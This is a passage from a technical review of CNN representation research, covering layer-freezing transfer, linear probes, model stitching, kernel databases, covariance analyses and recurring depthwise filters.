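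The first conclusion is sound, although shortcuts might help only in combination with depth. The second is weaker because the networks differ in width as well as depth. The output layer receives 512 numbers per image in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but 2,048 in the three larger networks. With all the convolutional layers frozen, only the output layer can learn the new classes, and in the larger networks it has four times as many features to work with. Retention jumps exactly where the width changes. A wide layer could keep information about fur and leaves that wasn't needed for the man-made classes, even if its most important features were quite specialised.

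Babaiee and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the top down and retraining the ones below. By the reasoning used in 2014, the result would mean that the later layers are general and the early ones specialised. They reject that conclusion too, and use the result to argue that a growing loss isn't a reliable sign of specialisation.

The reversed result makes sense if accuracy depends partly on how many layers can still learn. Each additional frozen layer leaves the network less able to adapt, so the layers frozen last appear to do the most damage, whichever end the freezing starts from. The two directions also test different abilities. Retrained upper layers must use what the frozen layers below provide, but retrained lower layers can learn to produce the patterns that the frozen layers above already distinguish. For example, they might turn photographs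 of birds into patterns that the upper layers treat like photographs of aeroplanes. Accuracy could then stay high even though the upper layers are specific to man-made things.

A falling curve therefore isn't enough to show specialisation. The original study is less affected, because its self-transfer control was meant to prevent this mistake. Babaiee and colleagues show no such control for the ResNets. When only the output layer is relearned, a control should lose almost no performance, so the loss in the small ResNets is probably real specificity. At intermediate depths, the ResNet curves mix the two causes that Yosinski and colleagues separated. The safest reading of both studies is that late standard convolutional layers can be quite specific to their task, but that the degree varies widely with the network and how it was trained.

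### Generality depends on the data

Experiments on other data support this reading. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) tested each layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a new task from the layer's frozen output. The networks, including a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34, were trained on CIFAR-10, and the probes had to recognise ten classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked well before the last layer and then fell. By the time an image reaches the later layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, the network can already separate the CIFAR-10 classes. The tunnel mostly compresses the result, which removes distinctions that another task might need.

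Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far this holds beyond small images and few classes in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each new dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the layer before the output by the probe accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100% means depth does no harm, and anything below 80% counts as a strong tunnel. When they averaged this ratio over the new datasets, 39 of the networks had strong tunnels and four had almost none.

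More classes, larger images and more varied training images all weakened the tunnel. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. In one VGG-style network, the decline began at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Among the widely used ImageNet models tested, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. This is compatible with the 92.5% of Babaiee and colleagues, who compared the transferred network with one trained on the new classes rather than with its own best layer. A network can transfer well from its last layer even if an earlier layer is more useful.

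Unlike the 2014 design, these probes retrain no intermediate layers, so they can't lose accuracy to co-adaptation. But they underrate early layers, because an edge detector can be useful for every visual task even when its output isn't enough for a linear classifier to tell cats from lorries.

The amount of data for the new task matters too. Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, gave the others new random weights and trained them to detect breast cancer in medical images. They repeated this with every possible number of frozen layers. The more medical images they used, the fewer layers it was best to keep. With 5,000 images per class, keeping the best number of layers worked about as well as the usual method of keeping everything but the output layer did with 50,000.

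They also varied the similarity of the tasks while keeping the labels the same, by making artificial versions of CIFAR-10. The crudest version matched only the average image of each class, a better one also matched the correlations between pixels, and the most realistic consisted of close reconstructions of the originals. They trained a network on each version and transferred it to the real CIFAR-10, with 384 training images per class. For the network trained on the crudest version, it was best to keep no layers, and the best number to keep grew as the versions became more realistic.

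The same frozen layer can therefore improve performance when training data is scarce and reduce it when data is plentiful. Yosinski and colleagues set a demanding standard by comparing their transferred layers with a network trained on about 645,000 images. A layer that falls short of that standard may still be useful for other tasks, and someone with only a few hundred images might do best to keep it.

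### Joining two finished networks

Retraining several layers can hide differences between networks, because the new layers may learn to compensate for unsuitable input. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced a stricter test, later called model stitching, in which a small new layer $s$, the stitch, connects the frozen lower layers of one trained network, $f$, to the frozen upper layers of another, $g$:

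$$h=g_{>l}\circ s\circ f_{\le l}$$

Here $f_{\le l}$ stands for the layers of $f$ up to layer $l$, and $g_{>l}$ for the layers of $g$ after layer $l$. Only $s$ is trained. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, so it can't detect new spatial patterns.

Suppose the lower layer comes from network C of the first section, with the diagonal edge detectors $V+H$ and $V-H$, and the upper layer comes from network A, which takes $V$ and $H$ as inputs. On a patch where $V$ would output 240 and $H$ would output 60, the units of C output 300 and 180 before ReLU. A stitch that takes half their sum and half their difference recovers 240 and 60, so the next unit of A computes its usual result, 2×240 − 3×60 = 300. Without the stitch, it would compute 2×300 − 3×180 = 60.

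Lenc and Vedaldi attached the lower layers of three networks to the upper layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One of the three was also trained on ImageNet, one on the scenes in Places, and one on a mixture of both. Without a stitch, the error rate was above 99%. With a trained stitch, the error rates were as follows, compared with 43% for the unmodified AlexNet.

| Stitch after | From ImageNet | From the mixture | From Places |
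|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The left-hand column can serve as a rough control, much like self-transfer, because both halves of the network learned the same task. After conv5, a stitch from the other ImageNet network adds 7 points of error and one from Places adds 22, so about 15 points are associated with the different training images. The same subtraction gives 8 points at conv4, 4 at conv3, 1 at conv2 and none at conv1. Compared with the random halves of ImageNet, this is better evidence that later convolutional layers are specific to their training data. However, it comes from single networks that differed slightly in structure, and even the worst combination was far better than guessing.

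In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak applied the test to many more pairs of networks. They measured the stitching penalty, the difference in error between the stitched network and the one that supplied its upper layers. They first stitched together networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, using ResNets of several sizes, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty was at most about 3 points at any depth. ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with labels could also be stitched at every depth to ones trained without labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points.

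Most similarity scores decline with depth, but stitching results show almost no such decline. When Bansal and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s, one trained with labels and one without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Both results can hold because a stitch only has to supply what the layers above it use, so it can ignore directions in which the networks differ if they don't affect the answer. Kornblith and colleagues found that late layers share only a few strong directions, which may be enough for ten classes.

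Depth did matter when the networks learned from different labels. Bansal and colleagues trained some ResNet-18s only to distinguish animals from objects, and others on images with 10%, 50% or all of the labels randomized. They then stitched the lower layers of each into a normally trained network. Layers from the first half of the network worked as well as the normal ones, unless all the labels had been random, but later layers worked worse.

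The amount of training data mattered most for the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers of a network on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the other layers on the full dataset. The result came within 2 points of normal training. In another experiment, lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network that had learned from only 10,000, although the two had not been trained together.

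### When a stitch succeeds for the wrong reason

Bansal and colleagues concluded that networks trained in different ways arrive at similar representations. To check that a stitch couldn't learn the task by itself, they attached an untrained network to the upper layers of a trained one. The stitching penalty was high, especially in late layers. But an untrained late layer doesn't separate the classes, so this control doesn't test a layer that separates them by the wrong features.

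Smith and colleagues tested such cases. In one, the lower layers came from a network trained only on plain coloured squares, and the upper layers came from a network trained to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained and tested the stitch on coloured squares, with each colour standing for one digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every depth.

The next experiments used ResNet-50s. The table gives the accuracy after stitching an ImageNet network into one trained to recognise ten bird species from pictures of their songs, and after feeding random numbers into an ImageNet network. The random numbers formed one cluster per class, so the classes were easy to tell apart but had no meaning.

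| Stitch before | ImageNet network into birdsong network | Random clusters into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Block 2 | 19% | 4% |
| Block 3 | 25% | 97% |
| Block 4 | 46% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 76% | 100% |
| Output layer | 88% | 100% |
| Upper network on its own task | 78% | 76% |

If the layer below already separates the classes, a stitch can send each cluster to a place that the upper layers associate with the desired answer, regardless of how the clusters came about. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and so on. This worked particularly well in later layers, even though the network doesn't represent a 0 and a 1 in the same way.

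In these examples, misleading matches were harder to produce at early layers, though Smith and colleagues point out that longer training of the stitch might have changed that. Even so, stitching is least informative at the earliest and latest layers. It may succeed at an early layer because nearly all the information in the input is still there, whatever the kernels are, and at a late layer because little more than the class remains.

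Other studies found that stitching doesn't even reliably identify corresponding layers. *Model Stitching* (2023) reported that a layer could be stitched successfully into almost any earlier position in another network. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested whether stitching would match a layer to itself when compared with all the layers of the same network. In ResNet-18, it did so only 64% of the time. Between two ResNet-18s with different seeds, stitching identified the corresponding layer 35% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA.

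Balogh and Jelasity blame the way people train the stitch. If the only goal is a correct answer, the stitch can produce activations that the upper layers never receive in normal use but that happen to trigger the right output. Their alternative, direct matching, ignores the answer and brings the stitched activations as close as possible to the normal ones:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|s(f_{\le l}(x))-g_{\le l}(x)\bigr\|$$

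Direct matching between networks found the corresponding layer in 66% of cases when judged by the stitched network's accuracy, and in 92.5% when judged by the remaining distance. Direct matching can be too strict, however, because it also penalises differences that the upper layers would ignore.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, instead change the training images. For each photograph, they start from noise and adjust it until the lower network responds almost exactly as it does to the photograph. The upper network may still respond quite differently to the two images. They train the stitch on the adjusted images to reproduce the upper network's normal responses, then test it on ordinary photographs.

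Suppose the lower network uses only colour and the upper one only shape. An adjusted image then has to match the photograph's colours but need not match its shapes. The upper network's response to it has little to do with the photograph, so the stitch learns nothing useful and fails the test. If both networks rely on the same features, the upper network responds similarly to the adjusted image and the photograph, and the stitch works. With this method, networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

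A successful stitch also needs a test in the opposite direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that one layer often predicts another well while the reverse fails, because the second layer has lost information that the first still has. A failed stitch may only reflect poor training. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reported that large vision models trained with very different data and objectives can be stitched reliably if the stitch is trained suitably, and that the combination often does better than the baselines. Stitching is therefore a practical way to combine models, but the experiments of Smith and colleagues make it hard to treat a successful stitch as proof that the models learned the same features.

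### Usable kernels and recurring kernels

Transfer and stitching both measure whether one network can use what another has learned, not whether it would have learned the same kernels on its own. The VGGs with frozen random first layers did almost as well as fully trained ones, even though two random sets of kernels have nothing in common. Similarly, despite the 92.5% result for ResNet-50, the network trained on natural things might have developed quite different kernels from the ones it received and be able to use either set.

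A loss of accuracy after transfer does not prove that two networks would learn different kernels. In the self-transfer control, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers 1 to 4 of the network trained on B and relearned the rest on B. Accuracy fell even though the frozen kernels had themselves come from training on B. Transferring identical kernels from a second network would presumably have led to a similar loss.

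Two layers can be almost interchangeable even when few of their individual kernels match, because a stitch can rebuild each missing unit from a mixture of others. The contrast is clearest in AlexNet's conv4. Lenc and Vedaldi could replace everything up to this layer with layers from another ImageNet network and lose only 3 points, but Li and colleagues found that 92% of its units had no match with a correlation above 0.5 in a second copy of the network. The two studies used different networks, but these had similar designs and the same training task.

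## Comparing the weights themselves, layer by layer

Comparing the weights is a more direct test of whether two networks learned the same kernels. Pooling all the slices of a layer is enough to compare spatial patterns, but comparing channel mixing requires aligning the networks first.

### A database of 1.4 billion slices

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, pooled 1,464,797,156 slices from 647 public networks trained on 71 datasets for 11 tasks. More than half of the networks (355) classify ImageNet photographs. The database contains only 3×3 slices from standard convolutions, so it excludes, for example, the 7×7 kernels in the first layer of an ordinary ResNet.

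They divided each slice by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted, and ran principal component analysis on the slices as lists of nine numbers. This turns every slice $f$ into the average slice $\bar f$ plus a weighted sum of nine components $v_i$:

$$f=\bar f+\sum_{i=1}^{9}c_i\,v_i$$

Nine components can reproduce any 3×3 pattern, so groups of slices differ in how often each value of the coefficients $c_i$ occurs. Gavrikov and Keuper drew a histogram with 70 bins for each coefficient and defined the shift between two groups $P$ and $Q$ as

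$$D=\sum_i a_i\sum_x\bigl(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\bigr)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

where $P_i(x)$ is the share of the first group's slices in bin $x$ and $a_i$ is the share of the variance along component $i$. Identical histograms give 0. With a single coefficient and two bins, a group split 50 to 50 and a group split 80 to 20 would have a shift of 0.42.

By this measure, different random seeds produce almost the same slices. Copies of a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 differed by less than 0.0006, and copies of MobileNetV2, a small depthwise network, by less than 0.03. However, shuffling all the slices within a trained layer would ruin the network, and $D$ between the original and shuffled layers would still be 0.

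### How slices vary with depth, task and images

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten equal parts by depth. They found that slices differed more between parts that were further apart, and that the last part differed most from the rest. They then compared the same part across different classifiers. The differences were largest in the last part, as the usual view predicts, but they were also large in the first. On this measure, early layers are less alike across models than middle ones.

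This is consistent with nearly all first layers containing edge and colour detectors, because two layers can contain the same kinds of kernels in different proportions, and the comparison also splits each colour kernel into three slices. First layers also have a wider range of shapes, with the leading component accounting for 26% of the variance, compared with 40% in the whole database. Even the energy profiles described earlier, which agreed almost perfectly between seeds, agreed less well between VGG and ResNet.

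Sampling noise may also have contributed. A first layer with 64 kernels and three colour channels has only 192 slices, fewer than three per bin, while a later layer with 512 channels in and out has 262,144. Two small samples can have quite different histograms even if they come from the same distribution. Pooling several layers into each tenth reduces this noise in deep networks, but not in shallow ones.

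The pattern also depends on the task. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, differed most in their deeper layers. Object detectors differed mainly in the first tenth of their layers, and face detectors in the first four tenths. Overall, though, classifiers, segmentation networks and object detectors had similar slices, and so did networks trained on most kinds of images. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that the choice of pre-training images matters little, as long as there are enough of them and they are varied.

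The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Gavrikov and Keuper mention that segmentation networks and detectors typically contain a classification network. If that network's weights came from ImageNet training, as they often do in practice, some of the similarity was inherited from those weights rather than learned again.

The clearest exceptions were medical networks and GAN discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminators' slices were close to random. In the medical networks, a large share of the slices in all but the earliest layers were close to zero. Such slices distort the comparison, because dividing each slice by its largest weight makes a slice that does almost nothing count as much as an important one. Networks far too large for CIFAR-10 had a related defect in their deep layers, where nearly all the slices were scaled copies of a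 single pattern.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the differences between models to these degenerate layers. But when they removed the layers and repeated the comparison, they found no clear correlation between degeneration and shift. They suspect their thresholds for detecting degenerate layers were poorly chosen, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

### Covariances of kernels

A covariance matrix can also summarise many kernels. It records how strongly the weights at each pair of kernel positions vary together, so a matrix for 7×7 kernels has 49 rows and 49 columns. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) computed one for each layer of ConvNeXt and of ConvMixer, a simpler depthwise network with kernels of up to 15×15.

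These matrices had a clear structure that changed regularly with depth. Neighbouring weights tended to have the same sign, and weights near the centre varied most. In early layers the variation was concentrated at the centre, and in later layers it spread outwards. Trockman and colleagues condensed this into a formula. If $p$ and $q$ are two positions measured from the centre of the kernel, and $g(p)=e^{-|p|^2/2\sigma}$ is a Gaussian bump, the covariance of the two weights is

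$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\bigl[g(p)\,g(q-p)+g(q)\,g(q-p)-g(p)\,g(q)\bigr]$$

apart from a correction that makes the matrix a valid covariance. With $\sigma=1$, the central weight correlates at 0.40 with the weight beside it, but the weights immediately to its left and right correlate at −0.24. Kernels drawn from this distribution therefore tend to be smooth, often with opposite signs on opposite sides, as in an edge detector. Only $\sigma$ changes from layer to layer, growing with depth.

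To test the formula, Trockman and colleagues drew random kernels from it, then trained the network with those kernels either frozen or trainable. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 50 epochs, using the better of two settings for the growth of $\sigma$.

| Network | Spatial kernels | Standard random start | Start from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frozen | 64.2% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Trained | 76.0% | 77.1% |
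| ConvMixer, 32 layers | Frozen | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| ConvMixer, 32 layers | Trained | 72.2% | 75.0% |

In ConvNeXt-Tiny, frozen kernels from the formula performed within a point of kernels trained from a standard initialization, and in the ConvMixer they did slightly better. Covariances from one network could also be used to initialize another. On CIFAR-10, covariances from a 32-channel ConvMixer were a better starting point for a 256-channel one than the larger network's own covariances. For a 32-layer network, the best starting point was covariances from an 8-layer network, interpolated over depth. But the formula worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, which may have a different structure.

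If a network does nearly as well with random draws as with trained kernels, the exact kernels can't matter much to its accuracy. Two layers can also have matching covariances without having matching kernels. For example, half the slices of one layer could be $V$ and half $H$, the vertical and horizontal edge detectors from the first section, each as often with its signs reversed. Another layer could have the diagonal detectors $(V+H)/\sqrt2$ and $(V-H)/\sqrt2$ in the same proportions, again with both signs. The two layers would have the same covariance but no slice in common. Matching covariances therefore can't show whether particular kernels recur, but Babaiee and colleagues later reported eight that do in depthwise networks.

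### Spatial eigenvectors from the second layer on

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard applied the covariance method to standard convolutions. They trained an 11-layer VGG, which has eight convolutional layers, and computed the covariance matrix of all the spatial slices in each layer. They then found the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are the principal components of that layer's slices.

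The first layer had its own set of eigenvectors. From the second layer to the last, the leading eigenvectors looked the same, apart from growing slightly wider and occasionally changing order. They also looked the same with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 kernels and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The layers differed mainly in how much of the variance each eigenvector explained. Gavrikov and Keuper had found something similar in their much larger collection, where the components usually looked alike across tasks and image types but their shares of the variance fluctuated.

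Guth and Ménard compared the eigenvectors by eye, and some of the agreement may follow from symmetry alone. If every pattern is as common among the slices as its mirror images and 90-degree rotations, then mirroring or rotating the grid leaves the covariance unchanged, and this almost determines the eigenvectors. Specifying nine perpendicular directions in nine dimensions normally takes 36 angles, but for 3×3 slices with this symmetry, only four can still vary. Photographs are not fully symmetric, since horizontal and vertical lines play different roles in them, and the different result for the first layer shows that the agreement isn't inevitable. Still, two networks could share eigenvectors mainly because both have smooth kernels with no strongly preferred direction.

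The same eigenvectors, slightly distorted, appeared when Guth and Ménard trained the network on ImageNet with random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain this by proving that, with random labels, the covariance of the first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the inputs. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights that favour no direction, and it describes the average over many training runs.

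This follows from symmetry. The two-pixel patches from the section on first layers vary in brightness, $u_1$, and in the difference between the pixels, $u_2$. If the patches are Gaussian, reversing the sign of the brightness in every patch leaves their distribution unchanged, and random labels don't depend on the patches. Training must therefore produce each kernel exactly as often as the same kernel with its response to brightness reversed. This means the covariance between the kernels' responses to $u_1$ and $u_2$ equals its own negative, so it is zero, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are eigenvectors of the weights' covariance as well as the patches'.

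Maennel and colleagues extended the argument to later layers and observed the first-layer alignment with real labels too. Their explanation is that a 3×3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the label, so real labels are nearly random relative to the patch. This explanation should hold less well in deeper layers, where each unit covers more of the image.

Maennel and colleagues also tested whether what a network learns from random labels is useful. A 16-layer VGG trained on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images learned faster on 25,000 new images than an untrained one, whether the new labels were real or random. They had first scaled the trained weights back to their original size, so larger weights alone don't explain the speedup. But the earlier training slowed learning when they used a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. They traced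 this to the later layers, which had specialised so much that many of their ReLU units no longer responded to new images.

### Aligning the channel weights

The slices of a 3×3 layer vary in only nine dimensions, while the channel weights of a deep layer vary in hundreds or thousands. To study the channel weights separately, Guth and Ménard gave every network the same ten frozen spatial kernels, the first five eigenvectors and their negatives. Each layer applies all ten to every input channel, passes the results through ReLU, and mixes them with a trained 1×1 convolution. They report that this restricted network keeps most of the original's accuracy, which suggests that most of what a network learns is in its channel weights.

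The method for comparing these weights comes from Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. They found that as networks become wider, the responses of two copies trained from different seeds become more nearly rotations of each other, and that the weights of the next layer rotate along with them. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the responses of the two networks to image $x$, one first finds the best rotation $A$ from one to the other, as in the Procrustes distance. For a unit in the next layer of the second network, with weights $w'$,

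$$w'\cdot\phi'(x)\;\approx\;w'\cdot A\phi(x)\;=\;(A^\top w')\cdot\phi(x)$$

This unit therefore gives the same output as a unit with weights $A^\top w'$ would in the first network, so $A^\top w'$ is the vector to compare with the first network's weights.

The responses of networks D and E, for example, differ by a rotation of 45 degrees, so a unit in D's next layer with weights (2, −3) is equivalent to a unit in E with weights (3.54, −0.71). For the first image, D's responses are (2, 0) and E's are (1.41, 1.41), and both units output 4. Rotating E's weights back raises the cosine between the two sets of weights from 0.71 to 1. In a layer with hundreds of channels, a typical rotation would make equivalent raw weights look unrelated.

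Guth and Ménard then compared the covariances of the aligned weights rather than looking for pairs of matching units. This comparison makes sense if the units of a layer are like random draws from a distribution that every network shares. Guth and colleagues had tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with scattering networks, which have fixed spatial filters and learn only their channel weights. They measured the covariance of each layer's weights and sampled new weights with the same covariance. The resulting networks were about as accurate as the trained ones if the layers were wide enough. The covariances therefore contain nearly everything these networks learned in training.

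A layer has too few units for an accurate estimate of such a large covariance, so much of the measured variation is noise. If the starting weights have variance 1 and a layer has as many units as inputs, random weights alone produce eigenvalues of up to about 4. The correction therefore sets eigenvalues of 4 or less to zero and shrinks the larger ones, for example from 5 to 2.6 and from 10 to 7.9. It also removes any learned features too weak to stand out from the noise, so the method can't detect whether two networks share them.

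For two corrected covariances $C_1$ and $C_2$, the similarity is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\|_*}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\,\operatorname{tr}C_2}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the sum of the singular values and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the total variance. Two layers that each have two equally strong directions, one of them shared, score 0.5. To make layers of different sizes comparable, Guth and Ménard rescaled the result so that 0 is the score of $C_1$ against a randomly rotated copy of itself. A score of 1 is what $C_1$ would reach against an estimate from a fresh random sample of units. If the raw similarity is 0.6, the random score 0.3 and the resampled score 0.9, the normalised similarity is 0.5.

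### Channel mixing by depth and by label

Two networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds had very similar channel covariances. Guth and Ménard also compared networks trained on different data, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The early layers of these networks matched well. Similarity fell gradually with depth, with no sharp boundary between general and specific layers, and most layers still had something in common. Deeper layers also used more directions, especially when the training set had many classes.

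The results with random labels were very different for channel mixing than for spatial patterns. Two networks trained on different random labels for the same images had similar channel covariances up to about the fifth layer. But when Guth and Ménard compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels, the normalised similarity was only about 0.2. These two networks shared a few directions, but the rest of their channel mixing was different.

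The usual claim that deeper kernels agree less therefore holds for channel mixing in these networks, but not for the spatial eigenvectors. For example, two networks might both have a deep slice that detects a vertical edge in an input channel, but that channel could represent fur in one network and brickwork in the other.

The measured decline in channel similarity depends partly on the decline in response similarity. The rotation $A$ is computed from the networks' responses, and where those are not close to rotations of each other, $A$ aligns them poorly. The aligned weights would then look different partly because of the poor alignment. Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations fit worse in deeper layers, so this may exaggerate the decline with depth. It may also have lowered the score for true against random labels.

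The experiments also cover a narrow range of networks. Guth and Ménard used only simplified VGGs, without biases or learned normalisation parameters. For the channel comparison, they reduced all images, including those from ImageNet, to 32×32 pixels, which leaves little spatial information for the deepest layers. Every network also had the same frozen spatial kernels, so the channel weights had to adapt to identical inputs from the spatial step. The channel weights might have agreed less if the spatial kernels had been free to differ.

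### Universal weight subspaces in convolutional networks

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025) makes the much broader claim that networks of the same design converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights in each layer, largely regardless of their training data and starting weights. Most of the more than 1,200 models they analysed are transformers or small add-ons to transformers. The convolutional evidence comes from ResNet-50s and the image generator StyleGAN2.

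The best test uses nine ResNet-50s trained from random starting weights on very different images, including everyday objects, scenes, faces, medical scans and house numbers. For each layer, Kaushik and colleagues pooled the slices of the other eight networks, ran principal component analysis, and kept enough components to account for a chosen share of the variance. They then replaced each slice of the ninth network with its closest approximation from those components, without retraining. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the networks, which was 81.0% before their slices were replaced.

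| Share of variance kept | Components from all nine networks | Components from the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

At 80% and above, it made almost no difference whether the tested network had contributed to the components. This is good evidence that the network's slices lie mostly along the same directions as those of networks trained on other images. The finding also extends Guth and Ménard's result to a deeper network and more varied data.

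However, these subspaces describe only spatial patterns, not channel mixing, because Kaushik and colleagues treated each 3×3 slice separately. Each of those slices has only nine dimensions. In the standard ResNet-50, 36 of the 52 convolutional layers they compared are 1×1, and a slice in those layers is a single number, which can't be compressed. At the 80% threshold, they count 2.1 million adjustable coefficients, or about 1.7 for each 3×3 slice in the network. That figure makes sense only if the 1×1 layers, which do most of the channel mixing, kept their original weights. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that networks trained on faces and on house numbers mix channels in similar ways.

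Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that nine networks are too few for a good estimate and describe the experiment as a stress test. They report accuracy only after changing all the layers together, so the results don't show whether the shared components fit early layers better than late ones. In a smaller experiment with five ResNet-50s, average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.6%, but some of those networks had been fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch, so they may have had similar weights from the start.

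For StyleGAN2, they approximated nine of the 13 common 3×3 layers with components from 19 other generators. This hardly changed a standard score for the quality and variety of the images, but it changed the individual images by about 10% of the full brightness range at a typical pixel.

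## Spatial kernels that recur at every depth in depthwise networks

Two networks can share eigenvectors or subspaces without sharing any individual kernel. Depthwise networks provide the best evidence that individual spatial kernels also recur, even in the deepest layers.

Depthwise networks keep spatial patterns separate from channel mixing, so researchers can study their spatial kernels alone at any depth. They also have far fewer kernels to study, with 512 in a depthwise layer of 512 channels, compared with 262,144 slices in a standard layer of the same width. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* points out that the depthwise convolution is the only step in a ConvNeXt block that combines neighbouring positions. The separation isn't complete across the whole network, because ConvNeXt's first layer and the layers that shrink the image between stages are not depthwise.

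### Sorting a million kernels

*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) shows randomly chosen kernels from networks trained on ImageNet. Kernels from depthwise networks had clear patterns at every depth, while those from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use standard convolution, looked shapeless. The paper leaves out the first layer, which is known to learn Gabor-like kernels.

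To count the patterns, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled the kernel to length 1, and had the autoencoder compress it to a single number between 0 and 1. They trained one autoencoder on more than a million 7×7 kernels and another on more than a million 5×5 kernels. They then fed evenly spaced numbers into the second half of the autoencoder to produce a spectrum of typical kernels, which they divided by eye into ten groups.

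Two of the groups resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow Gaussian bump minus a wider one. This function has a positive centre and a slightly negative surround, or the reverse with the signs flipped. Four groups resemble its first derivatives, which detect horizontal or vertical changes, and two resemble a second derivative. The last two are crosses, for which the researchers found no exact formula.

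A 7×7 kernel belonged to a group if its cosine similarity to the nearest typical kernel was above 0.7. The table gives the share of kernels that exceeded this threshold in models trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs.

| Family | Tiny version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 97% | 82% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 88% |
| HorNet | 81% | 69% |
| MogaNet | 81% | 55% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a revised ConvNeXt, and HorNet and MogaNet are depthwise networks with differently built blocks. The paper's summary figures for the share of recognisable kernels, over 95% for ConvNeXtV2 and over 90% for ConvNeXt, describe the better cases. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have more recognisable kernels, but within each of these families the share is lower in the largest version. More training data raised the share in the largest ConvNeXtV2 from 82% to 92%.

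A cosine threshold of 0.7 is strict enough to exclude chance matches. A mean-subtracted 7×7 kernel has 48 free dimensions, and two random directions in 48 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 in magnitude. But at a cosine of 0.7, the group's typical kernel accounts for only half of a classified kernel's variance, so kernels in the same group can still differ a good deal.

The mix of patterns changes with depth. In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, differences of Gaussians dominate the early layers. Crosses become more common in later layers and make up almost all of the last one. One layer of HorNet-Tiny has hardly any recognisable kernels, although the layers next to it have many, and the researchers could not explain why. In EfficientNet-B4, which has 5×5 kernels, one layer contains many square blocks that appear almost nowhere else. Two copies of EfficientNet-B4 trained from different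 seeds for 50 epochs had a similar mix of patterns in each layer. This is the study's most direct comparison between seeds, though it covers only one design.

Two experiments with ConvMixer suggest that networks do not always learn these patterns. When Babaiee and colleagues trained it on only ten ImageNet classes, or on CIFAR-10, the kernels had no clear patterns. Even on the full ImageNet, only 57% of ConvMixer's kernels passed the threshold. When the kernels were initialized as differences of Gaussians, crosses and derivatives, 96% passed after 50 epochs, and accuracy was 69.0% instead of 66.4%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the final kernels depend partly on the starting weights.

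### Moving depthwise kernels between networks

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues generalized from these observations. They proposed that some sets of spatial kernels apply to all visual data, and that depthwise networks tend to converge on them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they moved kernels between networks, starting with the 2014 split of ImageNet into man-made and natural things.

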